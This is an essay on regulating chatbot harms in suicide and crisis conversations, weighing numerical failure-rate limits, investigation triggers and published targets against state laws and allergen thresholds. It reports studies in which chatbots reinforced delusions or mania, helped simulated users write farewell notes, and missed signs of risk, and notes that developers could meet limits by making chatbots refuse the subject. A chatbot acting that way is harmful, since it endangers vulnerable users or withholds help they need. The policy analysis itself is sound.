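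A company that releases a chatbot knowing it sometimes fails has already accepted some injuries, even if it never states an acceptable rate. Not stating a rate makes that decision harder to challenge. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose numerical limits for high-risk AI systems and compare them to speed limits, through which society accepts some road deaths in return for mobility. They argue that an explicit number is "more honest" than an implicit one.

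They are right about honesty, but the comparison with driving is too reassuring. Most drivers share both the danger and the benefit of faster roads, while an unsafe answer about suicide endangers a small group. A regulator should therefore look at the risk to each member of that group as well as the total. Ten injuries a year among a million people is an annual risk of 1 in 100,000 for each of them. If those injuries were deaths, the risk would fall between the two British nuclear limits, where an operator must keep reducing it as far as is reasonably practicable. A chatbot developer with the same duty could not treat ten a year as an allowance.

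Connecticut has chosen something close to zero tolerance for minors. From 2027 a company may not offer them a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, as Tobey and colleagues explain. The Connecticut General Assembly's (2026) analysis of an earlier version of the bill gives encouraging self-harm as an example. No test can show that a language model is incapable of producing a particular answer, so a strict reading would ban these products for minors. A state may reasonably decide that children can do without AI companions. But if it applied the same rule to every chatbot and every age group, people would also lose the conversations that lead some of them to get help.

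The objection is strongest when it concerns who chooses the number. Levy and Perl don't say how an authority should choose, but they insist that it choose publicly and be able to defend its choice to the people affected. When the Dutch government adopted the 5 percent threshold for allergens, it could cite the agreement of patient organisations. For suicide, a regulator would need to hear from people who have survived an attempt and from bereaved families, who might not agree on any number.

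### How an unsafe answer differs from a trace of peanut

The danger of a bad output depends on who reads it and what came before it, but the formula treats all bad outputs as equally dangerous, like milligrams of peanut protein. Transluce found that recent models almost never endorsed suicide, but some still helped simulated users write farewell notes to their families. The same help could be kind to someone dying of cancer.

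Harm can also build up over one or many conversations. *Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma and colleagues, argues that people who act on a distorted belief can end up in situations shaped by it, which makes recovery harder. The chatbot may also become less reliable. In Kalinich and colleagues' experiment, models from every family got worse at detecting suicidal thoughts as the conversation went on, while the clinicians did not. The content of the conversation mattered more than its length.

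This problem is milder for allergen doses, where a person's threshold varies from one occasion to another. The Committee on Toxicity says that reactions to hazelnut also differ between regions, because a pollen allergy causes some people's reactions. Allergists deal with most of this variation by averaging over many people.

An AI developer could do the same with a larger unit than a single output, for example by limiting the share of at-risk conversations that contain an unsafe answer. It could also set separate limits for answers that carry different risks. Levy and Perl suggest such a "risk budget" for a car's automatic braking system, with a share for each type of failure. In the worked example, half of the ten injuries might be allotted to answers that encourage suicide and half to answers that miss a subtle sign of risk. If encouragement injures someone 1 time in 100 and a missed sign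 1 time in 10,000, the limits would be 1 in 100,000 for encouragement and 1 in 1,000 for missed signs.

Developers may also be able to prevent some of the decline in long conversations. When Kalinich and colleagues repeated the instructions to models during long therapy transcripts, the models typically recovered about 89 percent of the accuracy they had lost. These remedies make a limit possible, but they don't provide a response curve. A good answer late in a conversation can undo the harm of an earlier one, so more exposure can sometimes be safer, which is never true of peanut protein.

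People in crisis, unlike most people with a peanut allergy, may not know that they are at risk. This weakens warnings more than limits, which protect people whether or not they know. A warning label doesn't help a toddler with an undiagnosed milk allergy, but the toddler is still safer if a water ice contains very little milk.

A limit is harder to check when users conceal signs of risk, because detectors miss the users who say least. If models respond worse to subtle signs, as the tests reported by Axios suggest, the measured harm rate will be too low. Developers can partly make up for this by testing with simulated users who reveal little, like the guarded ones in VERA-MH, and reporting the results for those users separately.

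A biscuit recipe may stay the same for years, but a developer can replace a chatbot's model overnight. In Transluce's simulations, GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69 to 82 percent of conversations, while the newest models did so in about 2 to 36 percent. That was an improvement, but a bad update would reach everyone just as quickly. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially harmful conversations became more common in feedback from Claude users between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released two new models around that time, but the researchers could not tell whether the models were the cause.

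Food is less stable than this contrast implies. One lot of the Canadian chocolate bar had more than 200 times as much hazelnut as another. Software developers, unlike chocolate makers, can also give an update to a few users first and withdraw it within hours if something goes wrong. In the worked example, 1 percent of users would supply about 1,400 relevant outputs a day, enough to check a limit of 1 in 500 in just over a day. Checking a limit of 1 in 50,000 would take almost four months, and the developer might have another model ready by then.

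The hardest difference to deal with is that a chatbot conversation may help the person it endangers, while a trace of peanut helps nobody. A limit on unsafe answers can preserve this benefit, because a safe answer can usually give the same help. But a developer could meet that limit by having the chatbot avoid the subject, so refusals need a limit too.

A more radical solution would let benefits cancel out harms. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation may accept a risk if it has reduced other risks by at least as much. A developer could then accept ten deaths caused by its chatbot if the chatbot had prevented eleven. Mengesha and colleagues also say that a full analysis must consider net harm. Net harm is a sensible basis for deciding whether a chatbot should be available at all, but it would make a poor limit, because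 prevented suicides are very hard to count and the developer would have a strong incentive to overestimate them.

### Legal limit, trigger or target

A regulator could use a number such as 1 in 5,000 as a legal limit or as a trigger for investigation, and a developer could publish it as a target. Levy and Perl have proposed a scheme for legal limits, and Mengesha and colleagues have proposed a way of classifying trends that could serve as a trigger. Neither is a complete system for regulating chatbots, and much of the following table is therefore suggested here rather than taken from published proposals.

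| | Legal limit | Trigger for investigation | Published target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets it | A public authority | A regulator | The developer |
| Who checks it | Independent testers | The regulator, using company reports and outside data | Researchers and journalists |
| How a developer could game it | Test only easy conversations | Look for fewer bad answers, or count more mild cases | Choose a lenient test, or drop the target |
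| What happens on breach | No release, or a fine and a forced correction | The developer must explain and share its data | Bad publicity |

In Levy and Perl's scheme, an authority sets the acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it covers. Testers then sample the system's behaviour without needing access to its internal workings, and the company repeats the test after every material update. The scheme separates the value judgement about what failure rate is acceptable from the measurement of that rate, so critics can dispute each separately.

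The test is not ready for chatbots. It makes small changes to an input and checks whether the system still responds correctly. That suits a camera that has to recognise a pedestrian despite glare, but it doesn't show how a chatbot behaves over a month of conversation. The method also assumes that certain scores follow a bell curve, which is often untrue for language models when messages contain typing errors. One proposed remedy is to narrow the range of inputs until the assumption holds. A developer could abuse this by seeking a certificate for short, explicit conversations and leaving out long, ambiguous ones.

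The scheme also requires far more samples than necessary when failures are rare, because it relies on Hoeffding's inequality, a very general bound on sampling error. To show that a rate is below 1 in 50,000, a tester would need about 3.7 billion samples using Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 150,000 using the rule of three, if none of those samples failed.

Existing laws mostly regulate procedures instead. All 12 state laws that Tobey and colleagues compare require companies to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require a plan for users in severe or recurring crisis. Some of the standards are vague. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that Connecticut doesn't define "evidence-based methods" or "clinical best practices", so companies may not know what is sufficient. A numerical limit would be clearer,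 but it would need penalties large enough to deter companies from exceeding it. PPC Land's *Connecticut's AI bill targets companion bots, hiring tools and frontier models* reports fines of up to $15,000 a day for breaking the bill's rules on notices, or at most about $5.5 million a year, which a large developer could easily afford.

A trigger needs less certainty than a legal limit, because a false alarm leads to an investigation rather than the loss of a product. Mengesha and colleagues compare changes in exposure with changes in harm per exposure. If harm per exposure is rising and exposure isn't falling, they call the problem "escalating" and recommend an urgent response, including an investigation of the causes.

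Their example shows why a trigger shouldn't depend on the trend alone. They estimate that at-risk conversations in the United States tripled from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while bad conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Because the share of bad conversations fell from 60 to 33 percent, they classify the problem as "mitigating", even though the number of bad conversations rose by two thirds. After allowing for uncertainty, they give that label only 59 percent of the weight. A regulator could catch such cases by also investigating any developer whose rate of unsafe answers exceeds a fixed level, whatever the trend.

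A developer could keep its measured rate below that level by looking less carefully for unsafe answers, or by widening its definition of an at-risk conversation so that many mild cases dilute the serious ones. The regulator would therefore need the detector's error rates and a sample of conversations to check.

A regulator in Colorado could collect such figures through an existing reporting requirement. According to a bill summary from the Colorado General Assembly, companies must report to the attorney general every year on their protocol for suicidal users, and each violation of the bill carries a $1,000 penalty. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) announced an October hearing on rules to clarify these duties. If the annual reports also included the rate of unsafe answers, the attorney general could see which companies to investigate.

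A developer could publish a target immediately, since this requires no new law. The main weakness is that the developer chooses both the number and the test. Outsiders can check some of the results. Transluce released its transcripts and scores for others to examine, but it relied on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for special access to study their consumer apps. A company that did badly could refuse that access next time.

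Competition may also weaken voluntary targets. Anterola and colleagues warn that when one company adopts a threshold that is weaker or harder to verify, others face pressure to match it. They propose a shared way of measuring harm and a common minimum standard that still lets companies set stricter limits. Their paper doesn't cover everyday chatbot harms, but a shared measurement would be just as useful there. Two developers could both report 1 unsafe answer in 5,000 and mean different things if one counted only answers that encouraged suicide and the other also counted answers that missed signs of risk.

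Of the three uses, a trigger best suits what researchers know now. It requires a reasonable estimate of how often a chatbot answers badly, but not of how many of those answers injure someone. A legal limit would be easiest to justify for a narrow event, such as an answer that encourages a suicide attempt. Recent models almost never gave such answers in Transluce's simulations, so a strict limit would probably take little useful help away from users.
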